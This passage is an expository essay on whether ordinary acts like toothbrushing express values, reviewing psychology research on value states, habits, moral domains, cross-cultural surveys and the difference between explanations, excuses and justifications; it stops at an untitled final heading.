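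The same reasoning applies to toothbrushing. In a town where nearly everyone brushes, a survey could find no relation between brushing and caring about health, even if some people, like Ruth, brush because they value their health. That result would show that brushing is a poor way to tell people apart, but brushing might still not be value-neutral for each of them.

Studies of value-expressive behaviours also do little to show which ordinary acts reflect values, because the researchers have already decided which acts do, much as the survey designers did for the data Liscio used.

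### How values relate to 209 activities

In their first study, Skimina and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing list of 209 activities that nobody had chosen for their connection with values. The list includes making a bed, riding a motorcycle and drinking alcohol during working hours. The 703 people in the analysis reported how often they had done each thing in the past year. About two weeks later they filled in a questionnaire that measured 19 value traits.

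The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's score for each value, so the results reflect which values people prefer rather than how generously they rate. They also adjusted for age and gender.

Each link is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Most of the correlations were weak, and only two values had any above 0.30. Tradition correlated at 0.37 with following religious programmes on radio or television, 0.36 with saying a blessing at meals and 0.34 with praying. The freedom to think for oneself correlated at 0.32 with buying a book. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how often people do the act.

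Weaker correlations included those between hedonism and getting drunk (0.26) and between concern for nature and changing a habit to reduce one's environmental impact (0.25). People who gave more weight to obeying rules were slightly less likely to drink during working hours (−0.15) and slightly more likely to have worked on a retirement plan (0.14). A few results look odd, such as the positive correlation between concern for nature and going fishing or hunting (0.14).

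Housework had small links with several values. Washing dishes correlated at −0.14 with the wish for power over other people and at 0.14 with concern for equality and justice. The researchers suggest that people who want power avoid chores often associated with low status. That may be right, but the researchers adjusted only for age and gender. Living arrangements could also matter, because someone whose mother washes the dishes has little chance to express any value by washing them.

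Pairing 19 values with 209 activities gives nearly 4,000 correlations. In a sample of this size, about one in twenty would fall beyond 0.07 in either direction by chance alone, so a few of the smaller links are probably accidental. When the researchers combined the ten activities most closely related to each value, the correlation with the value averaged 0.32. This figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the ten activities using the same people's answers, but it suggests that many acts together reveal more about a person's values than one does.

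Skimina and colleagues found a clear set of associated activities for only four of the 19 values: freedom of thought, stimulation, tradition and concern for nature. Six others had a weak set, and nine had none worth mentioning. The researchers attribute this partly to the list of activities, which has few at work and few that involve cooperation or conflict with other people, so participants would have had little chance to show honesty as colleagues or loyalty as friends.

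The answer scale also makes it hard to link daily routines to values. Its highest option is "more than ten times in the past year", so people who do something every morning give the same answer as people who do it monthly. Nearly everyone would choose that option for toothbrushing, which would leave almost no variation for values to explain.

### Values at the moment of acting

In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states in real-time behaviors*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) studied what matters to people while they act. They recruited 374 people, mostly women and on average 24 years old, and sent prompts to their phones seven times a day for a week. At each prompt, participants described in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes. Participants reported 13,873 acts, about 37 each.

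Next, participants said whether another person or the circumstances had imposed the activity, or whether they had chosen it themselves ("This activity was my choice—I could either do or not do it"). They described 9,592 acts as their own choice and 4,254 as imposed.

They then rated how important nine goals had been to them during the activity, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Each goal represented one of Schwartz's values, such as "enjoy yourself" for hedonism and "avoid danger" for personal security. The researchers left out tradition because they assumed people seldom pursue it in everyday behaviour. In the survey of 703 people, however, tradition had some of the strongest links to everyday activities.

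The ratings for the acts that people had chosen reproduced Schwartz's circle. Goals that mattered at the same moment tended to belong to neighbouring values rather than opposing ones. The circle did not appear for the imposed acts.

This is some evidence that people act on their own values mainly when they feel free to do otherwise. But the evidence comes from the pattern of the ratings, which can fail to fit the theory even when people care a great deal. Suppose a shop assistant whose manager orders her to work on Saturday wants both to outsell her colleagues and to help the strangers she serves. These values are on opposite sides of the circle, so her ratings would not fit the theory, even though she could hold both values sincerely. When Skimina and colleagues returned to these data in 2019, they left out the imposed acts because they assumed that such acts do not reflect a person's true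 values.

The question about choice also separates free acts from forced ones, which is different from separating deliberate acts from automatic ones. Maria brushed absent-mindedly, but this would count as her choice because she could truthfully say that she might have gone to bed without brushing. The man with the late train chose his words with care, but he might say that circumstances forced him to explain himself.

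Later results support the circle only approximately. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, took similar measurements three times, 5 to 7 weeks apart, from overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. They analysed traits and states separately, both across people and within each person. All four patterns were stable, but each matched the theory only partly.

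In the 2018 data, the order of importance of values in people's activities also differed substantially from the order people gave them in general. Skimina and colleagues suggested that value states, meaning how important values are during a given activity, depend more on the situation than on a person's general ranking. Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, adds that value states vary more within one person than between people. An observer who watched someone for an afternoon would therefore learn more about the situation than about that person's value preferences.

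### What mattered while people cooked, travelled and washed

For the 2019 analysis, Skimina and colleagues kept 9,416 of the freely chosen acts and looked for those in which a value mattered unusually strongly. They first adjusted each rating for the person's own average. For seven of the nine values, they listed the acts that scored more than two standard deviations above that value's mean. No act met this standard for hedonism or power over resources, so they took the top 5% instead. The nine lists have 3,914 entries in total, and one act could appear on several lists.

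The table shows, for eight common activities, which goal accounted for the largest share of the entries.

| Activity | Goal that most often mattered strongly | Share of the activity's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television (except news) | Enjoying oneself | 49% |
| Sleeping | Gaining some advantage for oneself | 49% |
| Travelling by car, bus, tram, train or plane | Avoiding danger | 44% |
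| Preparing for school alone | Being better at something than others | 43% |
| Cleaning the house or washing clothes | Helping people one cares about | 36% |
| Working | Helping someone one did not know | 36% |
| Eating | Gaining some advantage for oneself | 28% |
| Cooking | Helping people one cares about | 27% |

Some of these results are easy to believe, such as the link between housework and caring for one's family. In others, participants seem to have understood the goals differently from the researchers. Skimina and colleagues meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to stand for control over money and influence, but participants linked it to sleep. The researchers conclude that participants took the phrase to cover any personal benefit. They also suspect that people who rated helping strangers as important at work were partly reporting that they did what their job required.

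The travel result affects how to interpret all the others. A woman who rates avoiding danger as important while on a bus probably does so because she wants to arrive unhurt, not because she boarded the bus to avoid danger. Skimina and colleagues accept that a value state may motivate an activity or be brought to mind by it.

Prayer illustrates the difference. In the survey, people who valued tradition more prayed more often, but how much people valued caring for family and friends in general had almost no relation to how often they prayed (0.01). In the phone study, caring for loved ones was among the values that mattered to people during religious practices, perhaps because they were praying for their families. Only the survey's link between tradition and prayer suggests that a value leads people to pray.

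In 14 of the 17 most common categories of activity, participants strongly linked what they were doing to two or more values. Sometimes these values were on opposite sides of the circle of values. For example, some people linked creative hobbies to achievement and others to caring for people close to them. The researchers suggest that some of these people may have been singing in a choir while others were doing woodwork, a difference that an observer would miss by recording only "creative hobby".

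The study has much less data on hygiene. Toothbrushing would presumably count as "personal care", which accounts for only about 45 of the 3,914 entries, judging by the published percentages. Nearly half of these concern gaining some advantage for oneself, which participants seem to have interpreted as any benefit at all. Enjoyment comes next, with about nine entries. Avoiding danger and meeting someone else's expectations have four or five each.

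These small numbers don't show that people regard washing as value-neutral. The phones sent prompts only between 9.30 am and 9.30 pm, so they missed much of the time when people wash and brush their teeth. Someone who had brushed their teeth for two minutes would also probably describe the whole quarter of an hour as getting ready for bed.

The study also does not show how much of daily life is value-neutral overall. At least 5,500 of the chosen acts appear on none of the nine lists, but the researchers designed the lists to pick out unusually high ratings, so most acts were bound to be left out. A more direct measure would be the number of acts for which participants rated all nine goals "not important at all", but the paper does not report it.

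### How much of a day runs on habit

Diary studies have tried to measure directly how much behaviour is habitual. In research published in 2002 by Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy, participants regularly noted what they were doing and thinking about. The researchers counted behaviour as habitual if people often repeated it in the same setting, and found that people were often thinking about something else while doing it. The psychologist Asaf Mazar says in the Forbes article *Our Mood Doesn’t Affect Our Behavior as Much as Our Habits Do* that Wood's research found more than 40% of daily behaviour to be habitual.

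The current estimate is higher. In *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing, how habitual it was and whether they intended it. They distinguished habitual instigation, in which a familiar situation leads a person to start an activity, from habitual execution, in which habit helps the person carry it out smoothly. For example, someone might go to brush their teeth because a film has ended, then move the brush from one side of the mouth to the other without thinking.

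Participants' answers indicated that habit had started 65% of the activities and helped people carry out 88% of them. Wood, Quinn and Kashy looked at repetition in a stable setting, while Rebar and colleagues asked people to judge their own habits, so the rise from the 2002 figure doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more habitual.

Habits and intentions often coincided. Some 76% of all activities matched what the person intended to do, and 46% were both intended and started by habit. These figures imply that about seven in ten of the activities started by habit were also intended, compared with about 86% of the rest. Grace Vincent, one of the researchers, stresses this agreement in AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), and suggests that people can use habits to maintain behaviour they want, such as healthy sleep.

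These results count against treating every habitual act as value-neutral, since people mean to do most of their habitual acts. They don't support treating every habitual act as value-laden either, because someone like Tom can intend to brush every night without valuing it. Rebar and colleagues asked about people's intentions, but not about what, if anything, they valued in the activity.

### What people can report about their own values

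Asking people how important a value was in something they did may prompt them to find that value in it. A man who has just eaten a sandwich may have been thinking only about lunch. If he then gets a question on his phone about whether it was important to him to help people he cares about, he may remember that he left the last slice of ham for his wife. His answer could be honest even if he only thought of this because he was asked.

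Participants could answer "not important at all", which limits the problem. But Skimina and colleagues discarded 97 reports in which people had rated all nine goals "very important", including some reports about eating and resting. A meal is unlikely to be a serious attempt to outdo others, avoid danger and help strangers all at once. Some people evidently agree that a value matters without thinking much about it, and less extreme cases would be harder to spot.

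Researchers can instead look for values in what people write when nobody has asked about their values. Ryan Boyd and colleagues did this in 2015 with open-ended essays and Facebook updates. Their method revealed more links between values and everyday behaviour than a standard values questionnaire did. Skimina and colleagues object that many of these links make little intuitive sense and suggest that researchers may need a theory of values to interpret them.

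People can also be wrong about why they acted. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood report an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants explained their behaviour mainly by their inner states. The research did not concern values, but a student who drinks coffee at nine o'clock mostly out of habit, and says it is because she is tired, could just as easily say it is because she values being alert.

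Self-reports may also miss values that are no longer on a person's mind. Suppose a man took up running after his father's heart attack because he wanted to live to see his children grow up. Ten years later, he puts on his shoes when the alarm rings and thinks about work while he runs. If he then gets a phone survey about what mattered to him during the run, he may rate every goal low. The habit exists because of something he values, but a question about the past 15 minutes will not reveal it.

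Psychologists disagree about whether such a goal still influences the run itself. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reviewed research on habit and reanalysed data on action slips, in which people make a familiar response by mistake. They concluded that situations trigger habitual responses whatever a person's goals are, although habits and goals can work together. If so, the runner's concern for his children explains why he formed the habit and perhaps why he has never tried to break it, but it doesn't prompt each run. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* argues that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-based explanations too easily and that a finer analysis of the same data supports them. If that is right, a goal may still be guiding the runner while he thinks about work.

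A researcher could learn more by asking him what would make him stop. If he says he would give up running if it turned out to be bad for his heart, that suggests he still runs for his health. But his answer is only a prediction, and what he did after a doctor actually told him this would be better evidence.

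## Why people draw the line in different places

Two observers could learn everything about the runner's motives and still disagree about whether his run is value-laden. One of them may not count health as a value, or may believe that behaviour expresses values only when it affects other people. They may also have grown up in places where people think differently about looking after one's body.

Psychologists have studied several of these differences, but often by asking what people regard as moral. This question is narrower than asking what they value, since someone can treat health or adventure as important in guiding their life without thinking it immoral to neglect either.

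### Whether cleanliness is on the list

To call toothbrushing an expression of a value, an observer has to say which value, and researchers' lists of values differ. The psychologist Milton Rokeach published one of the best-known lists in 1973. Half of its 36 values are "instrumental", meaning preferred ways of behaving, such as being honest or polite. The online book Psychological Self-Help reproduces these, including "Clean (neat, tidy)".

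Rokeach had no theory of which values to include. He collected values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then kept those that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another (Schwartz, 1994, *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*).

Schwartz's survey of 56 values includes "clean" (neat, tidy) as an example of security, alongside social order and national security. The Common Cause Foundation's (2023) redrawn map of his values shows both "Clean" and "Healthy". For toothbrushing, "healthy" seems the better match, since "neat, tidy" describes a made bed better than brushed teeth. The University of Michigan's *Value Cards For Core Values* (2017) include appearance as well as health and neatness, and a student brushing before a date might choose appearance.

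*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) defines 19 narrower values, none of which mentions cleanliness or health by name. The closest is probably personal security, defined as safety in one's immediate environment. An observer who used only these later definitions might not count toothbrushing as value-laden, even though two items in Schwartz's earlier survey fit it.

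Lists that cover only moral values leave even less room for toothbrushing. Moral foundations theory, which *Moral echoes* describes as one of the most influential frameworks in moral psychology, groups moral judgements under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Only purity has an obvious connection with toothbrushing, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* warns that researchers who understand purity differently will measure different things. Most people's toothbrushing might count as a matter of purity if purity means avoiding disease. If it means treating the body as sacred, Ruth's might count because she believes she has a duty to her body, but Tom's would not.

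Even if a list of values includes cleanliness, a particular person may not value it. Schwartz asked people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), with −1 for anything opposed to their values, so someone who brushes their teeth every night could still rate "clean" 0.

Schwartz also excludes wants that don't guide people across situations, so he counts security as a value but not thirst or a preference for blue ties. Tom's dread of the dentist's drill looks more like thirst, unless avoiding pain also guides him in other situations. Two observers could therefore classify his brushing differently even with the same list of values.

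### Moral, conventional, prudential and personal matters

The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied the reasons people give for thinking an act wrong. He and his colleagues asked children whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, if no rule forbade it, or if it happened in another school or country. Even young children typically say hitting another child would still be wrong, but they are more willing to accept calling a teacher by her first name if the school permits it.

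Turiel concluded that people distinguish morality from convention. They think moral rules apply everywhere, whatever an authority says, and justify these rules by appeal to welfare, rights or fairness. They think conventions depend on local rules and agreement.

Larry Nucci added a personal domain for matters people regard as their own business, such as their choice of friends or hairstyle. Researchers in this tradition also recognise a prudential domain, which covers a person's own safety, comfort and health. The hygiene examples below apply these criteria but do not come from Turiel or Nucci.

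| Domain | Why people object to an act | An example from hygiene |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | It harms others or treats them unfairly | A surgeon operates without washing her hands |
| Conventional | It breaks a shared custom or rule | A dinner guest flosses at the table |
| Prudential | It harms the person who does it | A man lets his teeth decay |
| Personal | They have no legitimate objection | A woman prefers cinnamon toothpaste |

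Toothbrushing is mainly prudential by these criteria. An observer who equates values with morality would leave it out, while one who includes people's concern for their own welfare would count it. Both could agree with Turiel about which domain it belongs to.

Some behaviour falls into several domains, and people emphasise different ones. Judith Smetana found that adolescents tend to regard the state of their bedroom as a personal matter, while their parents more often appeal to convention. If a teenager leaves clothes on the floor, his mother may see disrespect for the household, while he sees only a place to keep them.

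An observer would be wrong to infer from the mess that he has contempt for the household. The argument over it might still show that he values independence, even though he thinks the clothes are nobody else's concern. Someone who places an act in the personal domain denies that other people have authority over it, but may still care a great deal about it.

### When a preference becomes a principle

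People can also do the same thing for reasons from different domains. In 1997 Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess compared people who avoided meat mainly for health reasons with people who avoided it mainly for moral reasons. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and rejected a wider range of animal foods.

Rozin and his colleagues used "moralisation" for the process by which a preference becomes a moral matter, which they described as turning preferences into values. Their use of "value" is narrower than Schwartz's, because his survey includes health among the values. In Rozin's terms, only the moral vegetarians' diet expresses a value, while in Schwartz's terms the health vegetarians' diet could express one too.

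The psychologist Linda Skitka measures moralisation by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs and convictions, rather than deciding in advance which issues are moral. In 2005 Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. The result held after the researchers accounted for how extreme, important and certain people's attitudes were.

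Evidence suggests that people mean more than a strong opinion when they call something a matter of moral conviction. Two neighbours might both oppose a new casino, one because they believe gambling ruins families and the other because of the traffic. The first might refuse to have dinner with the developer, while the second might happily accept. Their votes against the casino would not show which of them had a moral objection.

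Most people seem not to see eating meat as a moral issue. In May 2025, Pew Research Center asked American adults whether various things were morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue (*American Trends Panel Wave 166 Survey*, 2026). For eating meat, 54% said it was not a moral issue, 41% called it acceptable and 4% called it wrong.

Other answers fit Turiel's criteria less well. Of the respondents, 26% said the death penalty was not a moral issue, and 29% said the same of patients ending their lives with a doctor's help. Few things, if any, affect a person's welfare more than death. Some respondents may have meant that these are legal, political or private matters, but they were not asked to explain.

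### Differences between cultures

The personal domain also varies from place to place. In the 1980s Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed people in Chicago and in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar. Hindu interviewees in Bhubaneswar thought it very seriously wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died. For Nucci's American participants, a haircut was a standard example of a personal choice.

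Buchtel and colleagues (2015) asked ordinary people in China and in Western countries for examples of immoral behaviour, then asked others which of these examples they would call immoral. Chinese participants were more likely to use the word for uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street, while Westerners linked it closely to harm. A Chinese annotator could therefore label a behaviour as value-laden when a Canadian annotator sees it only as bad manners.

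Levine and colleagues (2021) compared religious groups and found large differences in which norms they considered moral. Mormons and Muslims treated the norms of their own religion as moral, whereas Jews did not. Hindus did not seem to distinguish moral from non-moral norms in the same way as the other groups. A member of one faith might therefore see fasting as a moral act while a member of another sees it as a non-moral obligation, even if both take it equally seriously.

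These studies concern the boundary of morality, whereas Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked which everyday acts people associate with a value. They wanted to know whether countries differ more in the behaviour that brings values to mind than in the values people hold. Earlier research had found that country of origin accounts for only 2–12% of the variation in how important individuals consider values.

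In the first study, 630 people in Brazil, India and the UK, most of them students, described situations in which a given value mattered. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians who answered mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity, 57% of the British mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians.

Such large gaps were rare because answers varied so much within each country. Across all 23 values, at least half the participants mentioned the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in the UK and none in India. Hanel and colleagues had trouble understanding many of the Indian responses, which participants had written in English, so the comparisons with India are less reliable.

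The second study reversed the task: 677 students in Brazil and the UK saw descriptions of acts and chose which of six values each act served best, or answered "don't know". Students in both countries matched 86 of 137 acts to the value the researchers had in mind. The two groups' answers differed by 50 percentage points or more for only five acts.

One of the five was travelling, which 84% of the Brazilians matched to pleasure and 75% of the British to freedom. Another was living one's own life and not following the crowd. For this, 83% of the British chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle.

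The results suggest that people usually recognise an act as an example of a value even if they would not have thought of that example themselves. When people are asked whether an act is value-laden, their answer could therefore depend on whether the question mentions a value. A student in Cardiff who hears that someone has turned off a tap may not think of any value, but she will probably agree that saving water protects the environment if the interviewer asks.

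Hanel and colleagues did not offer "none of these values" as an answer, so their study shows how people choose between values but not how often they would consider an act value-neutral. Their participants were also mostly students from one city in each country, and the British sample was overwhelmingly female.

### How often people see a moral issue

Hofmann and colleagues (2014) tried to measure how common moral matters are in everyday life. They messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, they asked whether, in the past hour, participants had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. About 29% of the responses reported such an event.

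That figure is not the share of people's own behaviour that is value-laden, because it includes things other people did, even things participants only heard about. Participants' own moral and immoral acts make up a smaller share. But the question was about morality, so a participant who had spent the hour practising the piano because she values creativity would have had nothing to report. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as moral, so one person might have reported something that another would have left out.

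The latest international figures on what people consider outside morality come from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). Pew asked people in 25 countries, through interviews or online questionnaires, whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or "not a moral issue". The national samples totalled more than 30,000 people, according to the accompanying report, *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026).

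People in the United States and Australia were the most likely to call several behaviours "not a moral issue". Among Americans, 50% gave this answer for gambling and 55% for drinking alcohol. But the surveys in those two countries were mainly online, which may have affected the answers. The table therefore covers only the other 23 countries, where interviewers asked the questions by telephone or in person.

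| Behaviour | Lowest share saying "not a moral issue" | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 5% (Indonesia, Turkey) | 27% (France) |
| Having an abortion | 4% (Indonesia) | 33% (Canada) |
| Viewing pornography (not asked in India) | 9% (Nigeria) | 35% (Germany, Japan) |
| Gambling | 8% (Indonesia) | 41% (Canada, Germany) |
| Homosexuality | 3% (Nigeria) | 41% (Canada, Italy) |
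| Using marijuana | 6% (Indonesia) | 42% (Canada, Germany) |
| Using contraceptives | 15% (India) | 42% (Turkey) |
| Drinking alcohol | 10% (Indonesia) | 45% (Canada) |
| Getting a divorce | 13% (India) | 45% (South Korea, Turkey) |

None of these 23 countries had a majority who said that any of the nine behaviours was not a moral issue. People within a country also disagree. Among Canadians, 41% said gambling was not a moral issue, 30% called it acceptable and 27% called it unacceptable.

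Religion accounts for some of these differences, but not in the same way everywhere. In Nigeria, 39% of Christians said drinking alcohol was not a moral issue, compared with 14% of Muslims. In Israel, the shares were almost the same, at 24% of Muslims and 26% of Jews, even though 68% of Muslims there called drinking unacceptable, compared with 19% of Jews.

"Morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue" may also mean much the same to many people. When asked about drinking alcohol, 88% of Canadians and 86% of Dutch people chose one of these two answers. Canadians split almost evenly, with 43% calling it acceptable and 45% saying it was not a moral issue. Among the Dutch, 62% called it acceptable and 24% said it was not a moral issue. People in both countries seem about equally relaxed about drinking, so the difference could come from how they understand the answers or how translators worded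 them.

American answers over time support the same conclusion. The share calling alcohol morally wrong hardly changed, at 13% in 2017 and 16% in both 2022 and 2025. But the share saying it was not a moral issue rose from 55% to 62% and then returned to 55%, while the share calling it acceptable fell from 31% to 21% and then rose to 29%. Many Americans probably have no firm view about which of the two permissive answers to give, which is a more likely explanation than that they changed their minds about alcohol twice in eight years.

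The survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement when people are split between "unacceptable" and "not a moral issue". For instance, 49% of Mexicans called gambling unacceptable and 35% said it was not a moral issue. The two groups would probably react differently to a brother who gambles. But the question was only about morality, so the second group may include people who avoid casinos because they value thrift.

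### Whether the disagreement is only about words

The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) suggested a way to find out whether a dispute is merely verbal. The people involved try to state their disagreement without using the disputed word. If they find nothing left to disagree about, the dispute was about the word.

If annotators disagree about Maria's toothbrushing only because they mean different things by "value-laden", they would have nothing left to dispute once they explained what they meant. The same applies to an annotator using Schwartz's survey and one using the moral foundations. Both can agree that Maria cares about her health and that neglecting it would wrong nobody.

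Some of the differences between cultures may likewise be verbal. A Chinese participant who calls spitting immoral and a Canadian who calls it disgusting could disapprove of it equally and be equally ready to tell someone to stop. If so, they differ mainly in how broadly they use the word "immoral".

Other disagreements persist when everyone uses the same definition. Suppose that a moral wrong is an act that harms someone or treats them unfairly. Turiel and his colleagues pointed out that Hindus who condemned acts like the son's haircut in Bhubaneswar often believed that these acts harmed the dead, for example by preventing the father's soul from receiving salvation. Someone with that belief can apply the same definition as Nucci's Americans and conclude that the haircut is a moral wrong rather than a personal matter, because they disagree about what happens to souls.

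People can also disagree about the person whose behaviour they are interpreting. Two annotators may agree to call an act value-laden only if a value motivated it, but disagree about whether Ruth was thinking of her duty or just of going to bed. Asking Ruth might resolve this, but giving the annotators more instructions would not.

People often classify the same behaviour differently because their reasons for it differ, not because they disagree about where the line is. Someone who is vegetarian for health reasons can correctly say that avoiding meat does not express a moral conviction, and a moral vegetarian can correctly say that it does. A rule that classified the behaviour the same way for everyone would be wrong about one of them, however precise its definitions.

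The moral vegetarian may go further and say that other people ought to regard eating meat as a moral issue. No definition will settle that disagreement with the 54% of Americans who don't. Someone who only wants to know what each person values doesn't have to take sides, but does need to record that the vegetarian thinks the matter is moral and that most Americans do not.

### Whether morality has a boundary to find

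The philosopher Stephen Stich doubts that morality has a natural boundary that researchers could discover and use to fix the definition. In *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (2018), he recounts how philosophers since the 1950s have tried, without reaching agreement, to say what makes a judgement moral. Some said that moral judgements must apply to everyone in similar circumstances, others that they must override other considerations, and others that they must concern people's welfare.

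Turiel's research seemed to let psychologists identify morality without settling the philosophers' argument. If people who object to an act because it is harmful also reliably think that it is wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities say, then these features form a natural group that psychologists could call morality. Stich argues that judgements often have some of these features without the others.

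Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more participants accepted the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was legal and common, than if it happened in the present. Whipping hurts as much in either century, so these participants seemed to treat a rule about harm as dependent on time and authority.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) described offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, to people in Brazil and the United States. Many participants, especially poorer Brazilians, said that such acts were wrong everywhere and that someone should stop them.

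Defenders of Turiel can answer that participants may have seen the cases differently from the researchers. Those who excused the officer may have thought that only harsh discipline kept an old ship safe, and so were weighing one harm against another. Those who condemned the use of the flag may have believed that it hurts others who love their country. These replies are reasonable, but they make it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. They also imply that an observer can't tell from the act alone which domain a person puts it in.

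The psychologist Audun Dahl (2023) accepts that people use the word "moral" in many ways, but argues that researchers can adopt and state a technical definition that suits their purpose without first finding a natural boundary. Dahl proposes defining morality as obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, together with the judgements, emotions and actions that arise from them.

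*A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy and Early Childhood* uses a similar definition and gives two reasons for having one. If researchers leave the word undefined, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or just use the word differently. If they let participants define it, anything a person or group calls moral counts as moral.

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* adds that psychologists need definitions more than biologists do. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they can all look at the same virus under a microscope. Nobody can observe a concern for purity this way, so what researchers measure depends on how they define it.

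Dahl successfully rebuts the claim that psychologists cannot study morality without a settled boundary, but researchers with other purposes can choose other definitions. *Hand over Heart Primes Moral Judgments and Behavior* quotes one by Jonathan Haidt and Selin Kesebir, who define moral systems by their function of restraining selfishness and making cooperation possible. A custom against spitting in the street could count as part of morality under this definition because it helps strangers share a pavement, but under Dahl's it would count only if people see spitting as a threat to others' health, rights or fair treatment.

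The objection to letting participants define their terms is also weaker when the purpose is to learn what they value. A psychologist studying when children begin to care about fairness needs the same definition for every child. But someone who wants to act on Ruth's behalf needs to know what matters to her, even if no theorist would call it moral. They can record that she regards brushing her teeth as a duty without agreeing that it is one.

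Under Dahl's definition, an observer would record nothing when Ruth brushes her teeth, because she is not thinking of anyone else's welfare or rights. That would be correct in a study of morality, but a study of what Ruth values would miss her concern for her body. A wider definition, which counts as a value anything a person treats as important in guiding and judging conduct, includes that concern. Toothbrushing would still not be value-laden for everyone, since Maria could brush the same way every night without any such concern.

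## When an explanation or justification states a value

A commuter train reaches the city twelve minutes late. It lost eight minutes to a broken signal and four at a junction, where the train company told the driver to wait for a connecting service. Three people explain the delay. The driver announces that a signal has failed. A passenger tells her employer that she is sorry to be late and that the signals were down. A company spokesman says that it held the train so that people from the other service would not have to wait an hour for the next train.

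A program that collects justifications might store all three statements in the same column, but an observer can learn much more about what anyone values from some of them than from others.

### Explaining, excusing and justifying

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation. People who justify an act accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, while people who excuse it admit that it was bad but deny that they were fully responsible. The sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman adopted this distinction in *Accounts* (1968) and separated both from explanations, which people give when nobody is finding fault.

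The driver's loudspeaker announcement is only an explanation. The passenger offers an excuse, because she apologises for being late and blames the signals. The spokesman offers a justification, because he argues that the company was right not to let the train leave, though it could have.

None of them names a value. The driver's word "failed" implies that the signal didn't do its job, but someone who hated trains would use the same word. If the driver adds "unfortunately", he expresses a judgement about the delay, unless he is reading from a script.

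The passenger never says that punctuality matters, but her apology makes sense only if being late is something to apologise for. Linguists call an unstated assumption like this a presupposition, and they often test for one by negating the sentence. Anyone who says "It was my fault" or "It wasn't my fault" takes for granted that something went wrong. The passenger therefore presupposes a standard of punctuality whether she accepts the blame or rejects it. This shows that she knows what her employer expects. She may expect the same of herself, or she may think that twelve minutes hardly matter and just want to keep her job.

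The spokesman says that some people got home earlier, but his listeners have to supply the value that makes this a benefit, such as care for stranded travellers. He also reveals a ranking, because the company delayed everyone on board by four minutes to spare others a much longer wait. Of the three accounts, only his contains evidence of a value preference. That preference is the company's, and he may privately think that trains should leave on time.

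Austin noticed that the same plea can be an excuse or a justification. A man who says he hit someone because he was provoked may mean that he lost control, or that the other man deserved it. Suppose the passenger was late because a stranger collapsed on the platform and she stayed with him. She might mean that she was too shaken to think about the time, or that staying with him mattered more than her meeting. Only in the second case is she telling her employer how she ranks the two. An observer who writes down only "late, helped a stranger" can't later tell which she meant.

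The occasion matters as much as the wording. If the driver repeats his sentence to an inspector who suspects him of dawdling, he is making an excuse, and he now presupposes that drivers ought to keep to the timetable. If the passenger texts "signals are down" to a friend on the next platform, she is only explaining. The spokesman would also only be explaining if he gave his reason to a statistician who records the causes of delays and has no interest in whether holding the train was right.

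Programs that look for values by searching for particular words have trouble with such cases. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* criticises an older list of moral words for treating each word as either belonging to a moral category or not, which can miss words that have a strong moral meaning only in some contexts. Frederic Hopp and colleagues therefore built a new dictionary from text that more than 500 people had annotated. Counting how people use a word in context is an improvement, but it can't distinguish the driver's announcement from his answer to the inspector, because the words are identical.

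Scott and Lyman also observed that people don't usually explain routine behaviour. Maria, for example, would have to explain her toothbrushing only if she stopped. A collection of justifications will therefore over-represent behaviour that somebody might object to, and may contain few signs of values that everyone in a community shares and acts on without conflict.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

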